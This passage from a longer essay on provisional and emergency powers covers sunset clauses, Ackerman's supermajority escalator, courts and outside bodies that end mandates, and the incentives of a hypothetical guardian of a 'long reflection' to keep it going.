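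The idea is popular in both parties. A Senate committee approved an early version by 11 votes to 2 in 2019, and the House passed a similar reform in 2021, according to Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers*. A letter published by the Niskanen Center records later committee votes of 13 to 1 in the Senate and a unanimous voice vote in the House. None of these bills has become law. A president would have to sign away some of his own power, or two thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto. Members of Congress would also have to vote on emergencies that they can now ignore. When 41 emergencies were in force, Congress had not voted to authorise any of them, according to Fox News' *Bipartisan effort underway in Congress to curb 'unchecked presidential power'*.

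The reform might change less than its supporters hope. FAS (2019) reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations under such a bill, though presidents might make fewer declarations or keep them for less time. The 2019 and 2023 versions also exempted emergencies that rely only on the 1977 sanctions law. That exemption covers most of the Brennan Center's list, including the Iran emergency.

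### Britain's temporary terrorism law

Britain's 1974 terrorism law required renewal votes from the start. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Within eight days, Parliament had debated the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act overnight and passed it with almost no dissent. The Act let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let the home secretary ban people from Great Britain without a trial. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary, called the powers draconian. They would lapse after six months unless both Houses renewed them.

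Parliament kept versions of the Act in force for 26 years. It renewed them about two dozen times, every six months at first and then every year, and replaced the Act with a new version in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The renewal debates rarely lasted more than a few hours, and members could accept or reject an order but not amend it. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s the Labour opposition usually voted against renewal and always lost, because the government had a majority.

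The danger was real for most of this time, and the IRA was still setting off large bombs in English cities in 1996. But the yearly votes were a poor test of whether each power was helping. Most of the useful scrutiny came from outside reviewers or when ministers introduced a new bill. Lord Jellicoe's review led to the 1984 Act, which limited each exclusion order to three years and the Act itself to five, but also extended the detention powers to foreign terrorism. Parliament removed the five-year limit in 1989.

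Labour won power in 1997 and let the exclusion powers lapse the next year. It then replaced the temporary law with a permanent one, the Terrorism Act 2000, just after the Northern Ireland peace agreement had removed most of the reason for the original law. The new Act was milder in some ways, since a judge rather than a minister approved longer detention.

### The sunset clauses of the PATRIOT Act

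The US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House, insisted that some of the act's new surveillance powers expire. As a result, sixteen sections had a sunset clause, so they would lapse at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. One of them, section 215, let investigators demand business records with an order from a secret court.

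| Expiry date of section 215 | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | After two short extensions, renewed it to the end of 2009 with changes |
| December 2009 | Extended it for two months in a defence spending bill |
| February 2010 | Extended it for a year, unchanged |
| February 2011 | Extended it for three months, unchanged |
| May 2011 | Extended it for four years, unchanged |
| June 2015 | Let it lapse for a day, then restored it with a ban on bulk collection |
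| December 2019 | Extended it for three months in a temporary spending bill |
| March 2020 | Let it lapse |

At the first deadline, in December 2005, senators blocked the renewal and won some safeguards, including audits and a right to challenge an order in court. But Congress made fourteen of the sixteen sections permanent. Only section 215 and a section on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone kept an expiry date.

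The renewals of 2010 and 2011 had little to do with how the government was using section 215. Since 2006 it had been using the section to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Few members of Congress understood this, because the programme was secret. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed it in 2013, and in 2015 Congress banned the programme. The expiry date mattered because the section's defenders needed a new law and had to accept the ban to get one. But without Snowden, Congress might well have renewed the section unchanged again, because few members would have known how it was being used.

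In 2020 the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill to renew Section 215 of the Patriot Act, Trump threatened a veto, and the House gave up on the bill. Section 215 therefore lapsed, although investigators could still use it in cases that had begun earlier. The same deadlock would have kept the section in force if it had been permanent.

### What research on sunset clauses has found

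Legal scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses are worthwhile. Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), defends them as a way to learn. Legislators know very little just after an attack, and they can correct their mistakes more easily if they have to reconsider the law with a few years of evidence. Texas has had some success with this approach outside emergencies. Since 1977, most of its state agencies have faced abolition about every 12 years unless the legislature renews them. A commission with its own staff studies each agency first, and the state has abolished or merged more than 80.

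Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), doubted that Australia's sunset clauses had produced much serious review. In 2003 parliament gave the security service a power to detain people for questioning. The power was due to expire after three years, but in 2006 parliament extended it for ten more. Parliament repealed it in 2020, and the security service had never used it.

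A sunset clause can also help a law pass. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel (2015) studied bills in the US Congress of 2007–08 and found that adding one made passage more likely. Doubtful legislators can tell themselves that they are only agreeing to a trial. This isn't necessarily bad, but a sunset clause can therefore increase the total time a country spends under a power.

Suppose a permanent version of some power has a 60 percent chance of passing. Over twenty years, it would be in force for 12 years on average. A version that expires every five years unless renewed has a 90 percent chance of passing. If legislators renew it 80 percent of the time, it will be in force for about 13 years on average, longer than the permanent version. If they renew it 60 percent of the time, the average falls to just under 10. The two versions' averages are equal at a renewal rate of about 73 percent. These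 numbers are invented, and they ignore the chance that legislators would repeal the permanent version. But British terrorism laws had a renewal rate near 100 percent, and at that rate a sunset clause that wins over doubters does more to extend a power than to limit it.

### Ackerman's escalating majority

A legislature could stop renewals from becoming routine by making each one harder to pass than the last. Ackerman, an American law professor, proposes this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) for emergencies that follow a terrorist attack. He admires Rome's unrenewable six-month term but thinks modern countries can't copy it, because they would have to replace an experienced leader mid-crisis and because modern politicians make a lifetime career of high office.

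Under his plan, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, and for at most two weeks if it was not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The first two-month extension would require 60 percent, the second 70 percent, and each later one 80 percent. He calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator".

Consider a governing party with 62 of the 100 seats in a legislature. (Such majorities are not unusual. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party won 63 percent of the seats with about a third of the vote.) If the first approval lasts two months and everybody votes, the party needs this much help:

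| Vote | Months after first approval | Votes needed | Votes needed from the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| First renewal | 2 | 60 | 0 |
| Second renewal | 4 | 70 | 8 |
| Third and later renewals | 6, 8, 10 and so on | 80 | 18 |

The party can pass the first renewal alone if no more than two of its members rebel. It first needs opposition votes at the second renewal, four months in. From the third renewal onward, it needs 18 of the 38 opposition members, nearly half, every two months.

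Ackerman expects this to change behaviour well before a vote fails. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use his powers gently. Nervous legislators can support the emergency at first, when it would be approved anyway, and vote against it later without looking soft on terrorism. The governing party also can't easily campaign as the country's only saviour if the emergency depends on its opponents' consent.

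The PATRIOT Act gives some idea of how the plan might work, although it was not an emergency declaration. The House passed it by 357 votes to 66 (84 percent) in October 2001, then voted for renewal by 251 to 174 (59 percent) in December 2005 and by 250 to 153 (62 percent) in May 2011. Support fell as the attacks receded, which Ackerman's argument depends on, and neither renewal reached 70 percent. In February 2011 House leaders tried to pass a short extension under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote, and it fell seven votes short. It passed a week later under the ordinary rules. Members might have voted differently if the powers had depended on a higher threshold, so these figures are only suggestive.

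### Objections to the escalator

Ackerman himself objects that if a constitution provides convenient emergency procedures, officials may use them for middling crises that ordinary law could handle. He also admits that the escalator gives the executive a stronger reason to hide its mistakes, because bad news could lose it votes it needs. He would therefore give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. Section 215 suggests that he was right to worry about secrecy.

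Ackerman's critics mostly attacked what an emergency would allow the government to do. David Cole argued in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that a government should not lock up people it has no reason to suspect merely to reassure everyone else. Cole also trusted courts more than Ackerman did, and legislatures less. Because detainees would mostly belong to unpopular minorities, and many would be foreigners who couldn't vote, even requiring an 80 percent vote for renewal might not protect them. Tribe and Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), objected to separating emergencies from ordinary constitutional life at all. Ackerman's reply to critics, *This Is Not a War*, again warned of permanent damage to fundamental rights.

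The escalator can also end an emergency too early. With an 80 percent threshold, 21 members out of 100 can stop a renewal that the other 79 think vital. They may be wrong about the danger, or they may trade their votes for something unrelated. Ackerman accepts this risk because he is thinking of terrorism that strikes occasionally and doesn't threaten the state's survival. He says his design could not contain the pressures of a violent uprising that went on for years. A rule that almost guarantees an ending within a year would be reckless for a danger that could destroy the country or a task that must take decades.

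A government could also let the emergency lapse and declare a new one, as Egypt's president did. The required vote would then reset to a simple majority. The escalator therefore needs a rule that a new emergency over the same danger resumes at the old threshold, and someone other than the government has to decide whether the danger is the same.

### Who can stop a renewal

Canada has come close to testing how much the composition of the legislature matters. After the attacks of September 2001, it allowed the police to detain terrorism suspects preventively and judges to compel testimony. These powers would expire after five years unless both houses of parliament extended them by a simple majority, much the same rule as Britain's. In February 2007 the Conservative minority government sought an extension, which the other parties defeated by 159 votes to 124. The powers had hardly ever been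 used, so the opposition risked little by ending them. Even so, the requirement for a simple majority was enough to end them once the government lacked one. The Conservatives won a majority in 2011 and restored the powers in 2013.

In Britain the opposition objected to renewal for more than a decade but could not prevent it. The American president can renew an emergency without a majority vote. Who votes therefore matters more than the expiry date, and much more than how often that date comes round. El Salvador's assembly, for example, votes every month on whether to extend the emergency and has not ended it.

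A higher threshold would not always help. A party with 62 percent of the seats could meet Ackerman's 60 percent threshold alone, and El Salvador's ruling party, which won 54 of 60 seats in 2024, could meet even his 80 percent threshold. Between those extremes, a rising threshold gives the opposition a veto without requiring anyone to prove that the danger has passed.

The expiry date matters most when politicians deadlock or lose interest, as with section 215 in 2020 and the swine flu emergency. A president who still wants an emergency will keep renewing it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would require him to win a majority vote in both chambers every year, so it would constrain him mainly when his party did not control Congress.

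## The record of outside judges: courts, voters and international bodies

A parliament that the government controls will renew almost any provisional power, so critics of provisional regimes have looked to courts, voters and foreign states instead. These outside judges have sometimes ended a provisional power against its holder's wishes. In other cases they have declined to judge, ruled years too late, or reached verdicts that the holder ignored.

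### Courts asked whether the danger has passed

The First World War filled Washington with government workers, and in 1919 Congress created a commission to hold down the city's rents for two years. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in 1921, but only for as long as the emergency lasted. Congress extended the law twice, and in 1922 declared that the emergency still existed. The owners of the Chastleton apartment house argued in court that the emergency had ended before the commission cut their rents that August.

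In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the owners could well be right that the emergency had ended. He wrote that a law resting on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases". Judges should respect what a legislature declares about present conditions unless it has made an obvious mistake, but its declarations about the future are only prophecy. Holmes said it was common knowledge that the government now needed fewer workers in Washington, and the owners had evidence of a lot of new building. He said the Court would have had to hold that the law had lapsed if the case had been about April 1924. Because it was about 1922, he sent it back to a lower court to establish the facts.

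Despite this hint, the House was considering a text a week later that declared that the emergency still existed, according to the Congressional Record (1924), and in May Congress extended the law for another year. In *Peck v. Fink* (1924), the D.C. Circuit held that this extension had no constitutional basis. The judges warned that Congress could otherwise keep extending a temporary law indefinitely.

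The judges could end this emergency on their own, because the commission's power depended on them more than most emergency powers do. A landlord who wanted to evict a tenant for paying only the lower rent the commission had set had to ask a court, so the commission's orders lost their force once the courts stopped honouring them.

The power to deport enemy aliens does not end when the fighting does. American officials arrested Kurt Ludecke, a German Nazi who had quarrelled with his party and escaped from one of its concentration camps, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered, the attorney general ordered his removal under a 1798 law that applies during a "declared war". Ludecke argued that the law no longer applied because the war was over.

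In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Ludecke by five votes to four. Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that a war does not end when the shooting stops, and that ending it is "a political act". Hugo Black, dissenting, called the continuing war with Germany "a pure fiction". The Allies were governing Germany, and President Truman had told Congress that March that almost three years had passed since the war ended. Truman did not formally end the state of war with Germany until October 1951.

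The difference in subject may partly reconcile the two cases. Judges can find out whether flats are scarce, but they are badly placed to contradict a president about relations with a defeated enemy while American troops are still occupying it. Subject doesn't explain why, a few months before *Ludecke*, the Court also let Congress keep national rent controls as a war measure. In a footnote, Frankfurter explained the difference by how the laws were drafted. Congress can end a power on a fixed date or at a defined event, he wrote, but if it grants a power for the duration of a war, it leaves the politicians to decide when the war is over. He declined to say whether a court could ever find that a war existed only on paper.

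Even judges who are willing to decide may rule too late. President Trump has used the same 1798 law, which also covers an "invasion or predatory incursion", against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. In August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge by three of them because the government had already deported them, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). The court did not decide whether the president could use the law this way.

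European judges have had to consider whether an emergency must end at all. After September 2001, Britain's parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if he could not deport them. This required the government to suspend part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which states may do only in a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), eleven of the detainees told the European Court of Human Rights that such an emergency must be temporary, and that this one had no end in sight.

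The judges answered that they had never required an emergency to be temporary. The one in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years, and Parliament had reviewed the new detention powers every year. But the judges added that the longer an emergency lasts, the harder it may be to justify the response. They ruled for most of the detainees on another ground, that the measure was disproportionate because the government had locked up foreigners but not British citizens who posed the same danger.

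Britain's highest court had already ruled the same way in December 2004, and Parliament had replaced the detention power three months later. Both courts accepted the government's claim that there was an emergency but ruled against the measures it took. Judges seem to find it easier to strike down a measure than to declare a danger over, perhaps because they would be blamed for any later attack. Taiwan's justices also set a date for the old Assembly members to leave in 1990 without ruling on whether the rebellion was over.

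### Nepal runs out of extensions

Nepal's Constituent Assembly first met in May 2008, after a ten-year civil war, and abolished the monarchy the same day. It was also the country's parliament. The interim constitution gave it two years to write a permanent constitution, and allowed up to six months more if a state of emergency delayed the work. There was no state of emergency, but the members could amend the interim constitution by a two-thirds vote, and they did so to give themselves more time.

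| Date of extension | Extra time |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | One year |
| May 2011 | Three months |
| August 2011 | Three months |
| November 2011 | Six months |

The leaders' wish to stay in office was only part of the reason for the delay. The parties disagreed about whether to draw provinces along ethnic lines, which mattered a great deal to groups that had never had much share in government. They also had to settle what would happen to thousands of former Maoist fighters. But each extension removed the pressure to compromise, and the leaders tended not to bargain seriously until the last week before a deadline.

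A few days before the Constituent Assembly's term was extended for the fourth time, Nepal's Supreme Court ruled that this extension would have to be the last. If the Assembly had not finished the constitution within six months, its term would end and the country would need an election, a referendum or some other lawful arrangement. In May 2012 the government proposed three more months anyway. The Court blocked the proposal on 24 May, and the Assembly's term expired at midnight on the 27th without a vote on a constitution.

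Nepal's judges announced the Assembly's end six months ahead, and the politicians let it happen. The judges didn't need soldiers to enforce the ruling, because the government would have had to find two thirds of the members to defy them, and two of the largest parties were turning against another extension. In Pakistan, the governor-general had used police to shut the Assembly before the judges ruled.

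The court's closure of the Assembly caused serious problems for Nepal. The interim constitution had no procedure for electing a second Constituent Assembly, and the prime minister's plan to hold elections in November 2012 collapsed. The country had no parliament for about twenty months, so governments made law by ordinance. In March 2013 the parties agreed to put Khil Raj Regmi, the chief justice of the court that had closed the Assembly, in charge of an interim government. Although this was a poor way to run a transition, Regmi held an election that November and handed over power.

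The second Assembly adopted a constitution in September 2015. An earthquake that April had pushed the big parties towards agreement, and they could also build on the first Assembly's work. The Maoists and several parties from the southern plains had lost many of their seats, and people in the plains protested that the new provincial borders were unfair to them. More than forty people died in the unrest before the constitution was adopted. The ruling therefore affected the constitution's content as well as its timing.

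It is hard to say whether the Court acted too early. The parties had announced a deal on eleven provinces in mid-May 2012, but it fell apart within days, and three more months might have rescued it. But they had already had two extra years, and if a court keeps waiting because members are nearly finished, they have a reason to stay nearly finished.

### South Africa's agreed principles

In 1993, before South Africa elected its constitution-makers, negotiators agreed that a court would review the final constitution. The African National Congress wanted an elected assembly to write it, since the party expected to win the election. The white minority government feared what such an assembly might write. The two sides compromised on an interim constitution with 34 principles that the final text had to satisfy. The text could not take effect until a new Constitutional Court certified that it satisfied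 them.

South Africa's Constitutional Assembly, which was parliament sitting under another name, had two years to adopt a constitution by a two-thirds majority. The ANC held slightly less than that, so it needed votes from other parties. If the Assembly deadlocked, a panel of experts would try to resolve the dispute. If the panel failed, the draft would go to a referendum, where it needed 60 percent approval. If voters rejected it, they would elect a new Assembly. Nepal's interim constitution had almost no comparable provisions.

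The Assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996, at the deadline. In September the Court refused to certify it. Most of the text passed, but the judges found that it gave the provinces substantially less power than the principles required and did too little to protect the bill of rights from amendment. They also found that parliament could too easily dismiss the auditor-general and the public protector, who investigates misconduct in government. The Assembly amended the text within five weeks, and the Court certified it on 4 December.

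President Mandela's party accepted this refusal without much fuss. It had agreed to the principles in advance, and the judges had told it exactly which clauses to change. The negotiators had also left members little to gain from delay, so b in the stopping rule was close to zero. The interim constitution let the parliament elected in 1994 sit until 1999, so members didn't lose their seats by adopting the new constitution.

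One objection to the arrangement is that unelected negotiators limited what an elected majority could decide. Simply making the principles vaguer would not meet this objection, because they had to be detailed enough to reassure the minority and give the judges something definite to apply. South Africa also shows the limits of this kind of judge. The Court could compare one document with another, but it never had to decide whether South Africans were ready for majority rule, a question on which its judges would probably have disagreed.

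### Chile: why the commanders held Pinochet to the vote

A dictator can seldom credibly promise to obey the voters, because he commands the people who would have to enforce that promise. In Chile, however, General Augusto Pinochet did not command all of those people.

The commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police seized power together in September 1973. Pinochet, the army commander, soon became president. The regime's 1980 constitution, which Chileans approved in a vote held without electoral registers, gave him an eight-year term from March 1981. When it ended, the four commanders would name a candidate, and voters would accept or reject him. If they rejected him, Pinochet would stay for one more year and then hand over to the winner of an open election.

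The commanders chose Pinochet as their candidate, and in Chile's plebiscite of 5 October 1988 about 56 percent of valid votes went to "No". Government officials were slow to release the figures that night. The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, arrived at the presidential palace for a meeting and told reporters that the "No" seemed to have won. Matthei later said that Pinochet asked the other commanders for extraordinary powers at that meeting and that they refused. Pinochet accepted the result and left the presidency in March 1990.

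In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), the political scientist Robert Barros draws on the Chilean junta's own records to argue that it was four organisations that needed protection from one another. From the mid-1970s Pinochet held executive power, but passing a law or changing the constitution required all four commanders to agree. That rule stopped him from legislating alone, and the navy, air force and police valued it because it preserved their independence from the much larger army. Most scholars had previously assumed that a dictatorship cannot bind itself, and had treated the constitution as having no practical effect.

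The 1980 constitution continued this bargain. If the other commanders had let Pinochet set the plebiscite aside, they would have shown that none of the constitution's rules bound him, including the ones that protected them. They also had little reason to take that risk, because a "No" vote would end only his presidency and leave the rest of the constitution, which they liked, in place.

The constitution had also created the Constitutional Tribunal, which helped make the vote credible. In 1985 it ruled, by a narrow majority, that an independent electoral court had to supervise the plebiscite. Later laws provided for proper registers and for party observers at the polls. The opposition also ran its own count, so by the evening of the vote too many people knew the result for anyone to change it quietly.

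There is some evidence against Barros. In 1978 Pinochet had the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, removed for opposing his growing personal power, so the junta's rules did not always protect its members. But Pinochet had needed the support of the navy and police commanders to do this, and in 1988 they did not support him. He also had less to lose by leaving the presidency, because he remained head of the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life, and an amnesty covered most of the regime's early crimes. British police arrested him in London later in 1998 on a Spanish warrant, which may have made other rulers more wary of stepping down.

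### League mandates: the pupil, the tutor and the inspector

After the First World War, the victors divided up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire, and governed them as "mandates" under the League of Nations rather than annexing them outright. Article 22 of the League's Covenant applied to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves". For the former Ottoman lands, the governing state was to advise and assist "until such time as they are able to stand alone".

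The League of Nations' mandate system placed political tutelage under outside supervision. Each governing state sent a yearly report to the Permanent Mandates Commission, whose members were mostly former colonial officials from other countries. The Commission could question the state's representatives but could not visit the territory, and it could only advise the League's Council. The League's Covenant did not define what it meant for a territory to "stand alone".

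The question became practical in 1929, when Britain announced that it would support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932. In 1931 the League's Council adopted five conditions for ending a mandate. The territory needed:

- a settled government that could run essential services
- the ability to maintain its independence and its borders
- the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory
- enough money for the ordinary needs of government
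- laws and courts that gave everyone equal and regular justice

The new state also had to give guarantees, including some for minorities. This was a far better test than Sun Yat-sen's because an outsider would apply it, although almost all of the outsider's information about Iraq came from Britain.

Britain wanted to end the mandate quickly because governing Iraq was expensive and unpopular, and a treaty signed in 1930 would let it keep its air bases after independence. The historian Susan Pedersen argues in *Getting Out of Iraq—in 1932* (2010) that a friendly independent state suited Britain better than a supervised mandate. The Commission worried about the Kurds and the Assyrian Christians. The British high commissioner, Francis Humphrys, told its members that if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, the moral responsibility would be Britain's. As late as the spring of 1932, British planes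 were helping to suppress a Kurdish revolt, which is hard to reconcile with the third condition.

The Commission gave way, and Iraq joined the League in October 1932. In August 1933 Iraqi soldiers and tribesmen massacred Assyrians in and around the village of Simele. Estimates of the dead range from about 600 to several thousand. Most Iraqis had wanted independence and had every right to it, so the massacre does not show that Britain should have stayed. For the Assyrians, though, ending the mandate was an early error, the kind a holder with a negative b will make. As Vermeule's objection would predict, the Commission knew less than Britain, and Britain used what it knew to get out of the mandate.

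South Africa held a League of Nations mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia, that let it govern the territory almost as part of its own country. After the Second World War, it asked the new United Nations for permission to annex the territory. The General Assembly refused, and South Africa rejected UN supervision. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate had survived the League and that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone.

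| Year | What the outside judges found | What South Africa did |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | The mandate continues, and South Africa still has duties under it | Rejected supervision |
| 1966 | The Court dismisses a case by Ethiopia and Liberia on its president's casting vote | Stayed |
| 1966 | The General Assembly ends the mandate | Stayed |
| 1971 | The Court advises that South Africa's presence is illegal | Stayed |

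South Africa withdrew its troops from Namibia only after a long guerrilla war, international sanctions, and heavy fighting in neighbouring Angola against an army reinforced by Cuba. In December 1988 it agreed to leave in return for the departure of the Cubans. UN soldiers and police then supervised an election, and Namibia became independent in March 1990, more than 23 years after the General Assembly had ended the mandate. The legal findings helped to keep other states from recognising South Africa's claim and gave the eventual settlement its form, but they did not bring about the withdrawal on their own.

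### Bosnia's High Representative

The Dayton agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995 and created a High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the peace. Since 1997 this official has claimed the "Bonn powers", which allow him to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. The Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council appoints him, not the United Nations. The board is a group of states and international bodies that includes the United States, several European countries, the European Union and Russia.

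In June 2006 the Steering Board planned to close the High Representative's office within a year. In February 2007 it moved the target to 30 June 2008. According to its communiqué (PIC Steering Board, 2007), it relied on the High Representative's own assessment of the situation. Russia did not join the decision.

The Board replaced the date with a list in February 2008. The list, which the OHR (the Office of the High Representative) publishes, has five objectives and two conditions and is therefore known as "5+2":

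| Part of the list | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Objective 1 | Dividing public property between the state and lower levels of government |
| Objective 2 | Settling who owns military property |
| Objective 3 | Completing the settlement for Brčko, a disputed district |
| Objective 4 | Sustainable public finances |
| Objective 5 | Firmly established rule of law |
| Condition 1 | Signing an association agreement with the European Union |
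| Condition 2 | A "positive assessment" by the Steering Board, based on full compliance with Dayton |

Bosnia signed the European agreement within four months. It has also made progress on Brčko and public finances, but it has not settled the question of public property. The leaders of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority half of the country, most want the office closed, but they also want the property for Republika Srpska. Some politicians on the other side see the office as protection, so they have less reason to hurry. Any of them can keep the office open by refusing to agree.

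Even if they all agreed, the second condition would remain. An observer could check some items on the list, such as a signature or the passage of a law. But the last item is a standard, and the states that judge whether it has been met also appoint the High Representative. Republika Srpska's government maintains that the list has no legal basis because the High Representative's office drew it up itself, the broadcaster RTRS reported in October 2026. The government has an interest in making this argument, but any test is weaker when the holder of the power helps to write it.

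The Office of the High Representative in Bosnia had no permanent head in late 2026. Christian Schmidt announced his resignation in May, and the Steering Board failed to choose a successor in June, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). It failed again in July. According to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026), Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said both the EU and the United States wanted the office closed. But a dispute between the two was still delaying the appointment at the end of October, according to DTT-NET's *Bosnia still without high representative amid USA and EU dispute* (2026).

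The American diplomat Louis Crishock has run the office in the meantime. In his October report, he warned that Republika Srpska was drifting into a "creeping de facto separation" from the state (translated from Federalna's *Uoči sjednice Vijeća sigurnosti UN-a*, 2026). Milorad Dodik, who leads the main party there, answered that the report proved why the office should close. The quarrel may show that Bosnia still needs a foreign official to settle its disputes, or that its politicians will never settle them while a foreigner can do it for them. Hu Shih made the second point about tutelage in China.

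On 2 December Crishock said that the Board was still discussing a successor. Two days later Russia's embassy insisted that Bosnia had no High Representative and called for the office to close soon, according to Federalna's *Ambasada Rusije u BiH* (2026). Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports that the British peer Christopher Geidt has suggested appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline. The Board tried deadlines in 2006 and 2007 but moved them, so somebody other than the Board would need to enforce a new one.

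### Who has to agree, and to what

Three things seem to have helped outside judges: a standard written before the dispute, force or money that those in power did not control, and divisions among those in power. South West Africa had none of these for decades. Chile had all three, since its constitution set the vote eight years in advance and three armed services answered to other commanders.

| Case | Standard written beforehand | What backed the judge | If those in charge could not agree |
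|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, 2012 | A date | Parties that opposed an extension | The Assembly's term ended |
| South Africa, 1996 | 34 principles | The text needed a certificate to take effect | Experts, then a referendum, then an election |
| Chile, 1988 | A yes-or-no vote | The navy, air force and police | The result stood |
| Iraq, 1932 | Five conditions | Very little, but Britain wanted to leave | The mandate would have continued |
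| South West Africa, 1966 | None for taking the mandate away | Very little until the 1980s | South Africa stayed |
| Bosnia, since 2008 | Five objectives and two conditions | Foreign troops and money | The office stays open |

Six cases are too few to show how much each of these factors matters, and Bosnia counts against the whole list. The Office of the High Representative there has written conditions for closing, and the foreign governments that fund it are divided, yet it is still open after more than thirty years.

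Much of the difference depends on what happens by default when the people in charge disagree. Nepal's politicians needed two thirds of the Assembly to continue, and Pinochet needed the agreement of all the other commanders to escape the result of the vote. Disagreement ended the power in both cases. Bosnia's office stays open until the Steering Board agrees to close it, so disagreement prolongs it. A rule meant to use rivalry as a safeguard should therefore require rivals to agree before a power can continue. The drawback, as in Nepal, is that rivals can also end a body that was close to finishing its work.

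## The argument applied to a guardian of the long reflection

Nobody has set up a long reflection, so there is no record of a guardian deciding whether to end one. Any reason to expect a late ending has to come from the guardian's situation:

1. The guardian gains from continuing the reflection.
2. The reflection should end when moral views have converged, and convergence is a standard that calls for judgement, not an event that anyone can observe.
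3. Nobody outside the guardian can overrule its judgement.
4. If the guardian says nothing, the reflection continues.
5. So the guardian will tend to declare the reflection over later than it should, or never.

If everyone could observe convergence, they would at least know if a guardian ignored it. An outside judge, or a mandate that lapsed by default, could end the reflection whatever the guardian wanted. The philosophers who proposed the long reflection never described such a guardian in detail, and they could reject several of these premises.

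### Why would anyone want to stop?

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argued that the idea might be impossible and pointless. He doubted that humanity could remove the great risks without making momentous decisions along the way, or that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. He also asked, if people could keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years, "why would we ever want to stop?"

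Stocker's question applies to everyone, not just the officials in charge. A society that could manage a long reflection would be peaceful, safe and probably rich. The people who might one day live around other stars would have the most to gain from ending it, but most of them wouldn't exist yet and couldn't object.

In a 2021 essay, the economist Robin Hanson suggested how such contentment might develop. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) includes the essay among the main criticisms of the long reflection. Hanson thinks people would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. The guardian would then not have to cling to power, because the public would want it to stay.

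Hanson offers no evidence for this, and the historical evidence is mixed. Taiwan's students and many Soviet citizens did not learn to love the regimes they grew up under, but they could see how people lived elsewhere. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. If a reflection covered the whole world, people living under it would have no other society to compare with their own.

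A defender of the long reflection could reply that if people still want to keep reflecting after centuries of careful thought, their wish deserves respect. Continuing might even be the conclusion they have converged on. But people who had never known anything else would express the same wish.

The guardian's human members would have their own interest in when the reflection ended, because they would then lose a veto over the largest projects anyone could attempt. People in the Zurich experiments gave up money to keep control of a card game, so at least some members would probably value keeping the veto. Others might want to end the reflection early, to fix their own values in place while they still had the votes.

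The guardian may have reason to keep going even if it gains nothing by doing so. MacAskill said in an interview that if humanity may be around for billions of years, spending 10,000 of them on reflection is "absolutely nothing". The same could be said of the next 10,000. Under the stopping rule, if ending wrongly would be a million times as bad as waiting another year, even a guardian with no wish for office should wait until it is 99.9999 percent sure. Nobody has ever had evidence that good about ethics. A guardian that waited forever on these grounds would be applying the defenders' own reasoning, so critics would have to attack that reasoning instead of the guardian's motives.

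### If moral views never converge

MacAskill said in an interview, quoted by MichaelA, that we ideally want "a convergent goal between different sorts of values". He and Fin Moorhouse later argued that broad convergence is unlikely. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, they ask whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what is good and act on it. They think the answer is probably no, even under favourable conditions that include great wealth and superintelligent advisers.

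MacAskill and Moorhouse think the broad agreement among people today is misleading. Nearly everyone values health and wealth because they help with almost any aim. Once technology supplies plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants will favour increasingly different lives. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

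More reflection could even increase disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. In a purely random walk, the typical distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long would leave them about ten times as far apart. A guardian waiting for agreement would then see less of it with every century.

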